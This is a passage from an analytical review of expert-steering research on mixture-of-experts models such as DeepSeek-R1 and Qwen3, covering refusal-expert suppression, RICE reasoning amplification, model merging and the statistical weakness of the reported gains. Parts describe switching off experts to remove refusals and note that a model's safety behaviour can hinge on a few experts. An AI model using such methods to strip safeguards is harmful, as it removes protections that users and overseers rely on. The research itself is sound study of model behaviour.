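Athmaram and colleagues used better-matched controls in their tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they promoted the experts for religious words, those words were 3.7 times as likely as when they promoted random experts that run equally often, and 6.6 times as likely as with random experts whose outputs are of similar size. Differences in how often experts run or in the size of their outputs therefore can't explain that effect. It is still unknown whether they explain part of the effect on R1's refusals.

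### Did R1 keep its other abilities?

To check for side effects, Dahlke and colleagues ran MT-Bench on R1 with and without the ten refusal experts. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations in which another language model grades the answers from 1 to 10.

| Category | Original R1 | Ten experts suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.44 | 8.56 |
| Extraction | 8.88 | 8.95 |
| Humanities | 9.10 | 9.08 |
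| Maths | 9.45 | 9.35 |
| Reasoning | 8.17 | 8.48 |
| Roleplay | 8.95 | 9.22 |
| Writing | 9.07 | 9.13 |

The average over these categories rose from 8.72 to 8.97, and coding accounts for about two thirds of the rise. The blog post presents the higher average as a possible improvement, while the paper is more cautious and says further benchmarks are needed. There is no obvious reason why experts linked to refused political questions should make R1 worse at programming. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so a few answers that were better by chance could raise the coding score by a full point.

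Chance can hide the loss of a point in one category just as it can add a point in another, so MT-Bench rules out serious damage to R1 but not moderate damage. MT-Bench questions are also shorter than the problems on which R1 reasons for thousands of tokens. The science, maths and coding benchmarks that Su and colleagues used would be a more sensitive check, especially with several runs of each.

### Controls that would settle it

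*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) shows how to test whether experts have a specific role. The researchers asked two MoE models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages. For each question, they compared routing in the languages where the model answered correctly with routing in those where it failed, so the subject stayed the same while the outcome varied. They then switched off the experts they had linked to each question, about 20 on average, and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

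| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Chosen for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Same number of random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Experts chosen for another question are a particularly useful control, because the same method selected them. If suppressing them had done as much damage as suppressing the experts chosen for the question being tested, the method would have identified only experts that matter for factual questions in general. Dahlke and colleagues could run a similar control with the two sets of experts they already have. Suppressing the experts for English reasoning should not change refusals, and suppressing the refusal experts should not change the language used for the sums.

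Bandarkar and colleagues also found that some wrong answers became correct after they switched experts off. This happened in slightly under 4% of cases, compared with ordinary variation of about 2% between runs. They suggest that the models can sometimes reach an answer by another route when the usual experts are missing. Such backup routes could be one reason half of R1's refusals survived. Forcing the chosen experts on did not help the models answer, perhaps because the experts need information from earlier layers. That could also be why stimulation had so little effect on R1's refusals.

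To separate topic from behaviour in R1, researchers need questions on the same subject that R1 treats differently. Naseh and colleagues found many such questions. R1 censored 20 of their 30 questions about the Great Leap Forward and answered the other ten. When they translated their 10,030 censored prompts into Farsi, R1 censored only 61%. Experts that run more on censored questions than on uncensored ones about the same subject and in the same language would be much better candidates for a role in censorship.

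V3 is another useful comparison because it censored only about 13% of the prompts that R1 censored. DeepSeek trained both models from the same base, so many of their experts probably still have similar roles. If R1's ten refusal experts also run heavily in V3 on questions about China that V3 answers, they probably respond to the subject. If they run much less in V3, they are more likely to be involved in R1's refusals.

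Researchers should also measure what else changes when they suppress the ten experts. If the experts recognize Chinese places, R1 should get worse at harmless questions about Beijing's geography but refuse just as often on unrelated subjects. If they help R1 refuse, it should answer the geography questions as well as before and refuse less often on every subject.

Nobody seems to have published a replication on R1, V3 or a later DeepSeek model. The V4 models have different experts, so they would need a new search.

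## Can amplifying two experts make DeepSeek-R1 reason better?

Amplifying two experts probably doesn't make DeepSeek-R1 reason much better. In May 2025, researchers at Tencent and Zhejiang University reported that it raised R1's score on a maths competition from 73.3% to 83.3%, or three more problems out of 30. When they had R1 answer each problem 16 times, the gain was only 1.2 percentage points, and on the next year's competition R1 did slightly worse with the change.

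Wang, Chen and colleagues present RICE (Reinforcing Cognitive Experts) in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (NeurIPS 2025). The method looks for "cognitive experts", which they suppose direct the reasoning process. They describe the cognitive expert as a hypothetical construct and offer no theoretical argument that such experts exist, so the case for them depends on the experiments.

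### How RICE finds the experts

R1 writes its chain of thought between two formatting markers, an opening think tag and a closing one. RICE looks for experts that run at the opening tag and rarely anywhere else. To find them, Wang and colleagues recorded R1's routing on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition for secondary-school students, and computed the normalized pointwise mutual information (nPMI) between each expert and the tag:

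$$\mathrm{nPMI} = \frac{\log_2(k/M) + \log_2(T/K)}{\log_2(T/k)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of tags, and the expert runs for $k$ of them. $T$ is the total number of tokens, and the expert runs for $K$ of those. The result is 1 if the expert runs at every tag and nowhere else, 0 if the tag makes no difference to whether the expert runs, and −1 if the expert never runs at the tag.

Suppose R1 writes 30 answers of 10,000 tokens each, so there are 30 opening tags among 300,000 tokens.

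| Expert | Runs at opening tags ($k$) | Runs in total ($K$) | nPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| B | 30 | 300 | 0.75 |
| C | 30 | 9,375 | 0.38 |
| D | 15 | 300 | 0.63 |

Expert C runs for 3.1% of tokens, which is the average for an expert in R1. Experts A, B and C all run at every tag, so the one that runs least often elsewhere gets the highest score. R1 uses 464 routed experts at each tag, as it does at any other token. If these are mostly the same experts in every answer, RICE ranks them largely by how rarely they run during the rest of the reasoning.

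The full score also uses the closing tag and the word "Alternatively", with which R1 often switches to another approach:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{nPMI}(\text{opening tag}) - \mathrm{nPMI}(\text{closing tag}) - \mathrm{nPMI}(\text{"Alternatively"})$$

Wang and colleagues subtract these two terms because they want experts that start reasoning, and some experts run at both tags. An expert that never runs at the closing tag has an nPMI of −1 there, which adds 1 to its score. Most experts get this increase regardless of what they do, because only eight per layer can run at any one closing tag.

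The two highest-scoring experts in R1 for maths were expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29. The same two scored highest for physics questions from GPQA-Diamond and for all subjects together. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of general reasoning ability. But the opening tag is the same token in every subject, so an expert that responded only to the tag would also score highest in all of them.

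### What multiplying a gate weight by 64 does

Whenever the router selects one of the two experts, RICE multiplies that expert's gate weight by 64. It does not override the router's selection. The effect depends on whether the software then rescales the eight weights to their original total. The table shows both cases for eight experts that start with equal weights.

| | Original weight | Multiplied by 64, no rescaling | Multiplied by 64, then rescaled |
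|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified expert | 0.125 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| Total | 1 | 8.875 | 1 |

With rescaling, the amplified expert gets 90% of the weight, leaving 10% for the other seven combined. Without rescaling, the other seven keep their original weights, but the amplified expert's weight is eight times the normal total for all eight.

The appendix shows that the main results come from the version without rescaling. With rescaling, R1 still scored 80.0% on AIME 2024, but its score on AIME 2025 stayed at 63.3%, the same as without RICE. Its average over AIME 2025 and the three GPQA sciences fell from 70.9% to 68.8%. The gain on new problems therefore appeared only when the layer's output became much larger than anything R1 had produced in training. This shows that the result depends on whether the intervention includes rescaling, but it doesn't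 isolate the effect of the two experts, because rescaling also nearly eliminates the contribution of the seven others.

RICE may also act on very few tokens. If the two experts behave like expert A, RICE acts on only one token in each answer, the tag that comes before R1's reasoning. That could still affect the whole answer, because every later token can attend to the tag. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the two experts run. Applying the multiplier only at the tag in one test and only after it in another would show where the effect comes from.

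### The reported gains

With RICE, R1's score rose from 73.3% to 83.3% on AIME 2024 and from 63.3% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen3-235B, an MoE model from Alibaba, using two experts chosen from its own routing. Its score stayed at 86.7% on AIME 2024 and rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of two problems.

They compared RICE with two other ways of making R1 stick to one line of reasoning. One was a prompt, placed before or after the opening tag, that asked R1 to complete every idea. The other restricted tokens such as "Alternatively" while R1 wrote.

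| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified R1 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| Prompt before the tag | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Prompt after the tag | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Restricted tokens | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| RICE | 83.3 | 73.3 |

RICE led only on AIME 2024, by one problem, and Wang and colleagues used that same test to choose its experts and multiplier. On AIME 2025, it tied with the token restriction and with a plain request in the prompt.

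R1's reported average across the four subjects rose from 73.4% to 75.6%. The next table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of correct answers.

| Experts chosen from | AIME 2024 (of 30) | Physics (of 86) | Chemistry (of 93) | Biology (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified R1) | 22 | 79 | 46 | 15 |
| Maths or physics | 25 | 77 | 47 | 15 |
| Chemistry | 24 | 82 | 49 | 13 |
| Biology | 22 | 80 | 44 | 14 |

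The whole rise in the average comes from the three extra AIME problems. In physics, the score fell by two questions, from 91.9% to 89.5%, and over all 198 science questions R1's correct answers fell from 140 to 139. The experts chosen for biology made R1 slightly worse at biology. These differences are all too small to mean much, and they don't suggest that the experts help with the subject they came from.

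Amplifying the two experts showed no side effects on 50 general requests from the ArenaHard benchmark. GPT-4-Turbo compared R1's answers with those of an older model, and R1's score went from 91% to 92%. The biology and chemistry pairs scored 93% and 94%. With so few requests, a change of a point or two is probably noise.

### How much of the gain could be chance?

A score of about 75% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 8 points if we treat the problems as a sample of all such problems. The comparison is somewhat more precise, because R1 attempted the same 30 problems with and without RICE. But even if R1 solved three new problems with RICE and lost none, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

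Wang and colleagues also had many chances to find a good score. They tried amplifying one to five experts by nine multipliers from 2 to 512, for a total of 45 combinations, all on AIME 2024. As a control, they amplified two randomly chosen experts by the same nine multipliers.

| Multiplier | Top expert | Top two | Top five | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| 4 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
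| 8 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 32 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| 64 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| 128 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 13.3 | 63.3 |
| 256 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 73.3 |
| 512 | 63.3 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 63.3 |

The random pair's scores range from 63.3% to 76.7%, with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. If all 45 combinations had no effect and varied this much independently, the best of them would beat the average by about 10 points, which is the size of the reported gain.

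The table also contains the best evidence for RICE. With the top two experts amplified, R1 scored at least 80% at five of the six multipliers from 4 to 128, while the random pair never exceeded 76.7%, and a single lucky run can't explain that difference. But neighbouring settings may succeed on the same few problems for the same accidental reason. The scores also don't rise smoothly with the multiplier, since the top pair drops to 73.3% at a multiplier of 8, between two settings that did much better. Wang and colleagues tested only one random pair, and they don't say that it ran about as often as the chosen experts.

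AIME 2025 is a fairer test because the settings were already fixed. Solving three more problems there would be modest evidence for RICE, if the gain held when R1 answered the problems again.

### Sixteen answers to each problem

The main results come from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token, with one answer per problem. In the appendix, Wang and colleagues used the officially recommended sampling settings, which choose tokens partly at random, and collected 16 answers per problem. The improvement did not hold up in this test.

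| Model and test | One greedy answer, without → with RICE | Average of 16 answers, without → with RICE |
|---|---|---|
| R1, AIME 2024 | 73.3 → 83.3 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
| R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3 → 73.3 | 68.5 → 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 86.7 → 86.7 | 84.0 → 85.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 → 73.3 | 82.7 → 82.1 |

The four changes in the last column average 0.2 points. Each score is based on 480 answers, so the standard error of a change for R1 is at most about 3 points. The true effect could be a small gain or a small loss, but a gain of 10 points would almost certainly have shown up.

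Wang and colleagues suggest that RICE helps most when a model gets only one greedy attempt, because random sampling partly dilutes its effect. This is possible, but Qwen's greedy score on AIME 2025 was 16 points below its sampled average without RICE, and still 9 points below it with RICE, at 73.3%. This suggests more simply that the greedy run was a poor measure of what the model could do, and that almost any disturbance might have moved the score back towards the average.

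They also report the chance that at least one of eight answers is right, which changed little too. For R1 it rose from 88.3% to 89.2% on AIME 2024 and from 84.7% to 86.3% on AIME 2025. For Qwen it fell by 1.4 points on AIME 2024 and rose by 1.4 points on AIME 2025.

RICE may have changed how the models reason without making them more accurate. In all four greedy comparisons, the models scored lower with RICE on a measure of inefficient switching between ideas, such as 10.2 instead of 12.0 for R1 on AIME 2024. Accuracy changed less consistently. But Wang and colleagues don't report the switching measure for the random pair or the repeated samples, and R1's answers didn't reliably get shorter. On AIME 2024, they shrank from 9,219 to 8,317 tokens with greedy decoding but grew from 8,822 to 9,001 with sampling.

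The worked example is also less impressive than it first looks. The correct answer to the problem, the side length of a hexagon, is 80. Unmodified R1 suggested 80 more than once before settling on 1200/23. With RICE, R1 answered 80, but in the published excerpt it got there by guessing, "after struggling through all these approaches", that the answer had something to do with a harmonic mean.

### Thinking or formatting?

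Even a solid gain would not show that experts 182 and 126 do any reasoning. The opening tag is part of the format that DeepSeek trained R1 to use. The prompts that Wang and colleagues publish for their comparison methods already include the tag, so R1 receives it as input instead of generating it. R1 then has to begin its chain of thought, which in English nearly always opens with "Okay,". An expert that runs only at the tag might just recognize the tag and help produce that opening.

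The earlier evidence on words and routing makes this quite likely. R1's choice of experts depends heavily on the current token, so we should expect some experts to run almost exclusively at any token that always appears in the same position. RICE's formula would also select such experts for the marker that opens the user's turn, and nobody would call those cognitive. Amplifying them would be a much better control than amplifying a random pair, because they would also be rare experts tied to one formatting token.

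*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that a better score after steering a feature is not reliable evidence that the feature encodes reasoning, because simple changes to the words a model writes can raise the same scores. In its small test on the dense model Gemma-3-12B, strengthening three supposed reasoning features never improved the results, and one of them lowered the GPQA-Diamond score from 37.9% to 13.6%.

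Wang, Fayyaz and Peng looked for reasoning experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B without relying on tags. They used labels from their probe experiments, such as planning and checking. In their data, 29% of the passages labelled as checking contained no word that signals doubt. For each kind of passage, they picked the ten experts per layer whose use increased most in one dataset. They then identified the same kind of passage in other datasets by how often these experts ran.

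In layer 36, this ranked a matching passage above a non-matching one 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ignoring the first five tokens of each passage, where words like "Wait" usually appear, lowered the figure only to 73%. Some experts in that model seem to respond to the kind of reasoning and not just its opening words, although later words typical of that reasoning could still contribute. RICE offers no comparable evidence for its two experts in R1.

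### Later tests

No independent team seems to have repeated RICE on R1, but several have run it on other models, usually to compare it with their own methods.

In *TempoMoE*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on three MoE models that answer questions about images. The averages below cover six benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy without RICE | Accuracy with RICE | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
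| Kimi-VL | 75.6 | 74.3 | −6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.7 | 77.8 | −13% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 77.8 | 76.2 | −17% |

Accuracy fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. It fell for all three models on MathVista, a test of visual maths where a method for better reasoning ought to help. These models are much smaller than R1, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival method well when they use it as a baseline. Still, the results don't support the idea that amplifying experts linked to think tags generally improves reasoning.

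The same paper has a better way of finding such experts. For the same image and question, Zhang and colleagues asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning, then compared the routing. They kept only experts whose removal changed the length of the answer in the expected direction. But in Kimi-VL, favouring the "slow-thinking" experts on harder questions raised accuracy only from 64.5% to 64.9%.

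Do and colleagues object that thinking experts vary a good deal between samples and subjects, which makes them hard to reuse. The lists for Qwen3-235B fit this better than those for R1, since Qwen's top two experts differ for physics, chemistry and biology. (The appendix's list for maths in Qwen is evidently a mistake. It repeats R1's experts, including number 182, and Qwen has only 128 per layer.)

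Amplification may work better when researchers choose experts by their effect on the output. In *Ban&Pick*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed frequently used experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Most removals had little effect, but a few had a large one. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 80.67% to 84.66% when they added the few influential experts wherever the router already ranked them fairly high, and dropped less useful ones. AIME scores were averaged over five runs, so the gain is about six more correct answers out of 150, which could be chance. Using the same influential experts at every token brought modest gains when they were added to the usual eight. When each instead took the place of the lowest-weighted selected expert, the model did worse on two of three maths tests.

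Wang, Fayyaz and Peng tried amplifying and suppressing experts in four models from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, choosing their settings on separate development questions. Amplifying the experts for a kind of reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. Suppressing the experts for planning worked better. It shortened answers by a median of 30.4%, mostly by cutting repeated checks, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. On AIME 2026, accuracy rose by 2.1 to 3.3 points in three of the four models. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng did not test whether R1 would respond in the same way. The largest model they used has 120 billion parameters, less than a fifth of R1's total.

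## Do other interventions confirm that behaviour sits in particular experts?

Other interventions confirm that changing a model's experts changes its behaviour, but they give much less support to the idea that a behaviour sits in a few particular experts. The largest experiment on DeepSeek's weights replaced every routed expert at once. In a smaller model, removing one expert that seemed to carry a concept made no clear difference.

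### Merging R1 with V3-0324

In June 2025, the TNG group that had switched off R1's refusal experts described a way to build new models out of R1 and V3-0324. Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, mixed the weights of the two models without any further training. Each model's weights come in 91,991 blocks of numbers called tensors. For tensor $l$, the merged model uses

$$W_l^{*} = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 W_l^{\text{V3}} + \lambda_2 W_l^{\text{R1}} & \text{if } l \in S \text{ and } \lVert W_l^{\text{V3}} - W_l^{\text{R1}} \rVert > \delta \\ W_l^{\text{V3}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

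Here $\lambda_2$ is R1's share of the mixture, and $\lambda_1 = 1 - \lambda_2$ is V3-0324's. If a weight is 0.20 in V3-0324 and 0.30 in R1, an R1 share of 0.6 gives a mixed weight of 0.26. $S$ is the set of tensors the researchers chose to mix. The double bars stand for the root-mean-square difference between the two tensors, so the threshold $\delta$ excludes tensors that hardly differ.

In a full merge, $S$ contains every tensor. In an expert merge, $S$ contains only the routed experts, and everything else, including the router, comes from V3-0324. An expert merge with an R1 share of 1 therefore replaces all of V3-0324's routed experts with R1's. TNG released this model as DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera.

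Klagges and colleagues measured each model's ability by averaging its results on AIME 2024 and MT-Bench. They also started each answer with the opening think tag and checked whether the model later wrote the closing tag, as R1 does when it finishes reasoning. Every mixture they tried produced a working model.

As R1's share rose, ability improved gradually, but answer length jumped near 0.5. The closing tag appeared even more abruptly. Models with an R1 share of at least 0.504 usually wrote it, and those below that generally did not. Expert merges switched at about the same point, although their answers were shorter than full merges'.

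This abrupt change could come from a gradual change inside the network, because the closing tag competes with other tokens. For example, if its raw score relative to a single rival rose steadily from −50 in V3-0324 to +50 in R1, its probability would be 12% at a share of 0.48 and 88% at 0.52.

Chimera scored about as well as R1 and used about 40% fewer output tokens.

### Is R1's reasoning in the experts, the router or the rest?

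Klagges and colleagues hypothesize that R1's routed experts play a central role in its reasoning, and that the other parts of V3-0324 are good enough to coordinate them. A test with equal shares of both models supports this. As they raised $\delta$, the shared experts and then attention reverted to their V3-0324 versions, but ability stayed stable. Ability began to fall at a $\delta$ of about 3, as fewer of R1's routed experts remained in the mixture.

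The router result is the clearest. Chimera uses V3-0324's router and still reasons about as well as R1, so R1's ability does not depend on anything that only its own router learned. V3-0324's router must also choose suitable experts from R1's set. Experts with the same number therefore probably still have compatible roles in the two models, which makes it more reasonable to compare R1 and V3-0324 expert by expert.

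This doesn't show that R1 and V3-0324 route text in the same way. A router's choices depend on the hidden state, and the two models' experts produce different hidden states. Recording which experts Chimera and both parent models choose for the same text would show how much their routing differs.

The evidence about the experts' weights is of limited value. The routed experts hold about 97% of the parameters, so Chimera gets nearly all its weights from R1, and it isn't surprising that the two perform similarly. V3-0324 was also already capable, scoring about four fifths of R1's average in the tests by Dong and colleagues.

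The reverse swap, putting V3-0324's routed experts into R1, would be a useful test, but Klagges and colleagues did not try it. If the resulting model reasoned much worse than R1, R1's routed experts would be necessary for its full ability. If it reasoned about as well, the remaining 3% of R1's weights could also be enough for that ability.

The 3% of the model outside the routed experts affects how long R1 reasons. Chimera and R1 have identical routed experts, so the difference in their answer length must come from attention, the shared experts, the router or the other small parts.

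None of these results identifies particular experts, because an expert merge treats all 14,848 the same way. Swapping R1's experts into V3-0324 a few layers at a time, or only those that run most often on maths, could help identify which experts produce the behaviour.

### Finding experts with paired prompts

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, looked for smaller groups of experts. Their method, SteerMoE, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. It compares how often each expert runs on paired inputs. To find experts involved in answering from a document, the researchers gave a model the same question with and without a passage containing the answer. They counted only the tokens of the question and scored each expert by

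$$\Delta_i = p_i(\text{with document}) - p_i(\text{without document})$$

where $p_i$ is the share of those tokens for which expert $i$ runs. An expert that runs for 12% of the question's tokens when there is a document and 4% when there isn't scores 0.08.

Unlike the refusal experiment on R1, this design holds the wording of the question constant, so a word or topic in the question can't explain a high score. But an expert could still score highly because it responds to any long text before the question, whether or not it helps the model use that text.

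For every token, SteerMoE forces an expert on by raising its router score just above the highest in the layer, or switches it off by lowering its score just below the lowest. A forced expert gets only slightly more weight than the expert the router had scored highest, so this is gentler than multiplying a gate weight by 64, as RICE does. When SteerMoE switches an expert off, the next-ranked expert takes its place, while the TNG method leaves the place empty.

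The researchers tested six models, none from DeepSeek. They describe DeepSeek-V2-Lite in the paper but left it out of the experiments because of its licence.

Five tests measured whether a model answers from the document it is given, even when the document makes a false claim, such as that Google developed the iPod. The researchers used a sixth test, MCTest, which contains ordinary reading questions, to check for side effects. The table shows the share of all experts that they forced on or off, and the scores before and after.

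| Model | Experts changed | Average of five document tests | MCTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2% | 56.2 → 66.8 | 95 → 98 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 5% | 62.6 → 65.8 | 84 → 83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8% | 57.4 → 63.6 | 96 → 92 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8% | 57.8 → 68.6 | 95 → 95 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 17% | 44.6 → 52.8 | 98 → 95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 43% | 56.6 → 60.8 | 95 → 88 |

Scores rose in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and document test, and the average gain across all 30 was 7 points. The paper's headline gain of 27 points came from Mixtral on one test, where its score rose from 47 to 74. This is weak evidence that behaviour sits in particular experts, because the researchers changed 110 of Mixtral's 256 experts.

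Mixtral's score also fell from 49 to 28 on a test in which the document doesn't contain the answer and the correct response is to say so. Steering may have made Mixtral more likely to draw an answer from the document whether or not it contained one. Four of the other five models improved on that test, so this explanation doesn't fit all of them.

The best evidence that the choice of experts matters comes from Qwen3. On the test where Mixtral made its large gain, Qwen3's score rose from 81 to 86 when the researchers switched off the 100 highest-ranked experts, to 93 with 200, and to 97 with 500. When they instead ranked experts by the ratio of the odds of running in the two conditions, the score never exceeded 84. However, that ratio can be large for experts that hardly ever run, and switching those off changes little, so the comparison doesn't separate an expert's role from how often it runs.

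The largest safety gain was in Qwen3, whose share of safe responses rose from 7% to 27% on prompts designed to get around its refusals. Mixtral gained between 3 and 14 points on four sets of harmful requests, while most of the other models had little room to improve. Every model still answered all 100 harmless requests that contained suspicious-sounding verbs.

The experts linked to safe answers may partly respond to the wording of refusals. In Qwen3, the token "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most strongly associated with safe text. Security studies, including *SAFEx*, report that the safety behaviour of MoE models can be sensitive to a small share of their experts.

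### Experts for particular languages

Language is a better test, because a model's understanding of a language and its choice of which language to answer in are easy to measure separately. Bandarkar and colleagues found language-specific routing in the first and last layers of four models, with the strongest specialization in the last layers. The experts they identified for maths and medicine did not overlap with those for multilingual text.

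*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* reports another intervention, in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of the expert's use across the languages studied. They blocked these experts in the early, middle or late layers while the model solved maths problems in eight languages. The table gives the average share of answers that were correct and the average share that were in the right language.

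| Layers with blocked experts | Correct, own language's experts blocked | Correct, other languages' experts blocked | Right language, own experts blocked | Right language, other languages' experts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 84.5 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Early | 73.1 | 83.3 | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Middle | 83.6 | 84.2 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Late | 78.4 | 84.2 | 56.9 | 90.8 |

Blocking early experts damaged understanding, mainly in the two languages with the least training data. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8% in Swahili and from 84.8% to 53.6% in Bengali. Blocking late experts mostly changed the language of the answer. In French, the share of answers in the right language fell from 88.0% to 3.6% while accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%, which general damage to the model can't easily explain.

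But the comparison with other languages' experts is a weaker test than it looks, because an expert exclusive to Japanese rarely runs on French text. Blocking it should have little effect on French, whatever its function. The middle layers also have fewer exclusive experts, so blocking those experts is a smaller intervention. For both results, a better comparison would be to block random experts that run on French as often as the French-exclusive ones do.

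These findings don't closely match the R1 language experiment. Most of the experts that TNG switched off to make R1 reason in Chinese were away from the first and last layers. In Qwen3, blocking exclusive experts in the middle layers barely affected the language, and blocking the ones for English barely affected it at any depth. Either the two models handle language differently, or the experts switched off in R1 had a less specific role.

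The Qwen3 researchers also tried to improve performance by steering the middle layers towards experts that other languages share with English or Chinese. They changed each such expert's raw router score $g_i$ to

$$\tilde g_i = g_i + \lambda W_i \lvert g_i \rvert$$

where $W_i$ is the share of the expert's use that comes from English or Chinese, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. On maths problems in six other languages, average accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.7% with English as the guide and to 81.5% with Chinese.

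All the scores are multiples of 0.8, which is consistent with 125 problems per language. If so, English steering added nine correct answers in Swahili and only five in the other five languages combined. Steering the early or late layers instead made the results worse, which fits the idea that those layers need language-specific experts. Bandarkar and colleagues also steered the middle layers, which improved results only under specific conditions.

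### Changing behaviour while the routing stays the same

If a behaviour depended on which experts run, changing it should require changing the routing. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that ordinary steering vectors work in three MoE models despite routing, and that routing statistics did not reliably predict which vectors would work.

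In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results from ordinary steering on Mixtral, one of the same models, when they let the routing change than when they kept the original routing. They also compared coding and translation requests with versions of them that led the model to refuse. Routing changed little when the model refused, and much more when the task changed from coding to translation.

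They then steered six models, including the chat version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while largely preserving the router's choices. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 41.0% to 58.6%. A model can therefore become more truthful on this test while using mostly the same experts. The experts still matter because they process the altered hidden states, but a record of which experts ran would not show most of the change.

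### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A claim that a behaviour sits in certain experts can mean that they are necessary for it, sufficient for it or specific to it. The experts are necessary if the behaviour stops without them. They are sufficient, in a given setting, if forcing them on produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur. They are specific if changing them affects this behaviour and little else, and changing other experts doesn't have the same effect. An experiment can support one of these claims without settling the others.

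Athmaram and colleagues tested all three in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Forcing on the experts for clock times made the model write digits in the middle of Python code, so those experts were sufficient to produce digits there. To test necessity, they removed one expert for a concept at one layer, on prompts where the router had chosen it, and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert that wasn't linked to the concept. Removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the matched expert did, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04.

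The specificity test gave mixed results. Promoting the experts for religion raised the probability of religion words more than any others, and the same was true for money. But promoting the experts for nature, which run often on words about nature, made those words less likely and religion words more likely.

An expert that contributes to a behaviour can look unnecessary when it is removed, because other experts compensate. If experts A and B can each supply what a model needs to refuse a request, removing either one leaves the refusals in place, and only removing both would reveal their role. Fayyaz and colleagues think that load balancing makes such backups common, because it trains models to spread similar work over several experts. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that compensation may explain their own result, and propose removing experts in many layers together.

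Researchers can also mistake damage to the model for control of its behaviour. To refuse, R1 must recognize a request and respond with a particular kind of message, and many disturbances could interrupt that. If R1 stops refusing 50 questions but gives confused or off-topic answers to 30 of them, at most 20 of the changes are evidence that the experts control refusal.

Promoting experts briefly can also change the rest of an answer. When Athmaram and colleagues promoted the clock-time experts for only the first of 12 tokens, the share of digits in the text rose from 8.5% to 21%. Promoting them for the first four tokens raised it to 60%, compared with 79% for all 12. Each digit made further digits more likely, regardless of which experts ran next.

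The behaviours that TNG changed in R1 could spread in the same way. Once R1 has written a few words in Chinese, it is likely to continue in Chinese, and an answer that opens with an apology will probably be a refusal. Switching off experts for only the first few tokens would show whether they influence the whole answer or only how it starts.

### Which studies had the right controls?

Random experts are a fair comparison only if they run about as often as the chosen experts. Researchers also need to try several random sets and test unrelated abilities to detect general damage.

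| Study | Comparison experts | Do they run as often as the chosen ones? | Check for other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlke and colleagues, refusals in R1 | One random set of ten | Not matched | MT-Bench |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues, reasoning in R1 | One random pair | Not reported | 50 general requests |
| Fayyaz and colleagues, six models | Three random sets, for safety in GPT-OSS-120B | Not matched | Reading questions, harmless requests, fluency |
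| *Understanding Multilingualism*, Qwen3 | Experts for other languages | No, they rarely run on the tested language | Accuracy and language measured separately |
| Athmaram and colleagues, Qwen3 | 30 random paths for religion | Yes, in a separate comparison | Words for other concepts |

The three random sets of experts in GPT-OSS-120B did not change its safety at all, so the effect of the chosen experts was probably not due to chance. This doesn't rule out that the chosen experts had an effect only because they ran more often. The main experiments with DSMoE, which amplifies experts for a subject, had no random comparison. Athmaram and colleagues had the best controls, but their method did not transfer to DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

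Klagges and colleagues would need a different control, because they replaced every routed expert. Besides the reverse swap, they could replace randomly chosen groups of routed experts and plot ability against the number replaced. If one group of 1,000 carried over much more of R1's ability than other groups of that size, that would be evidence that the ability sits in particular experts.

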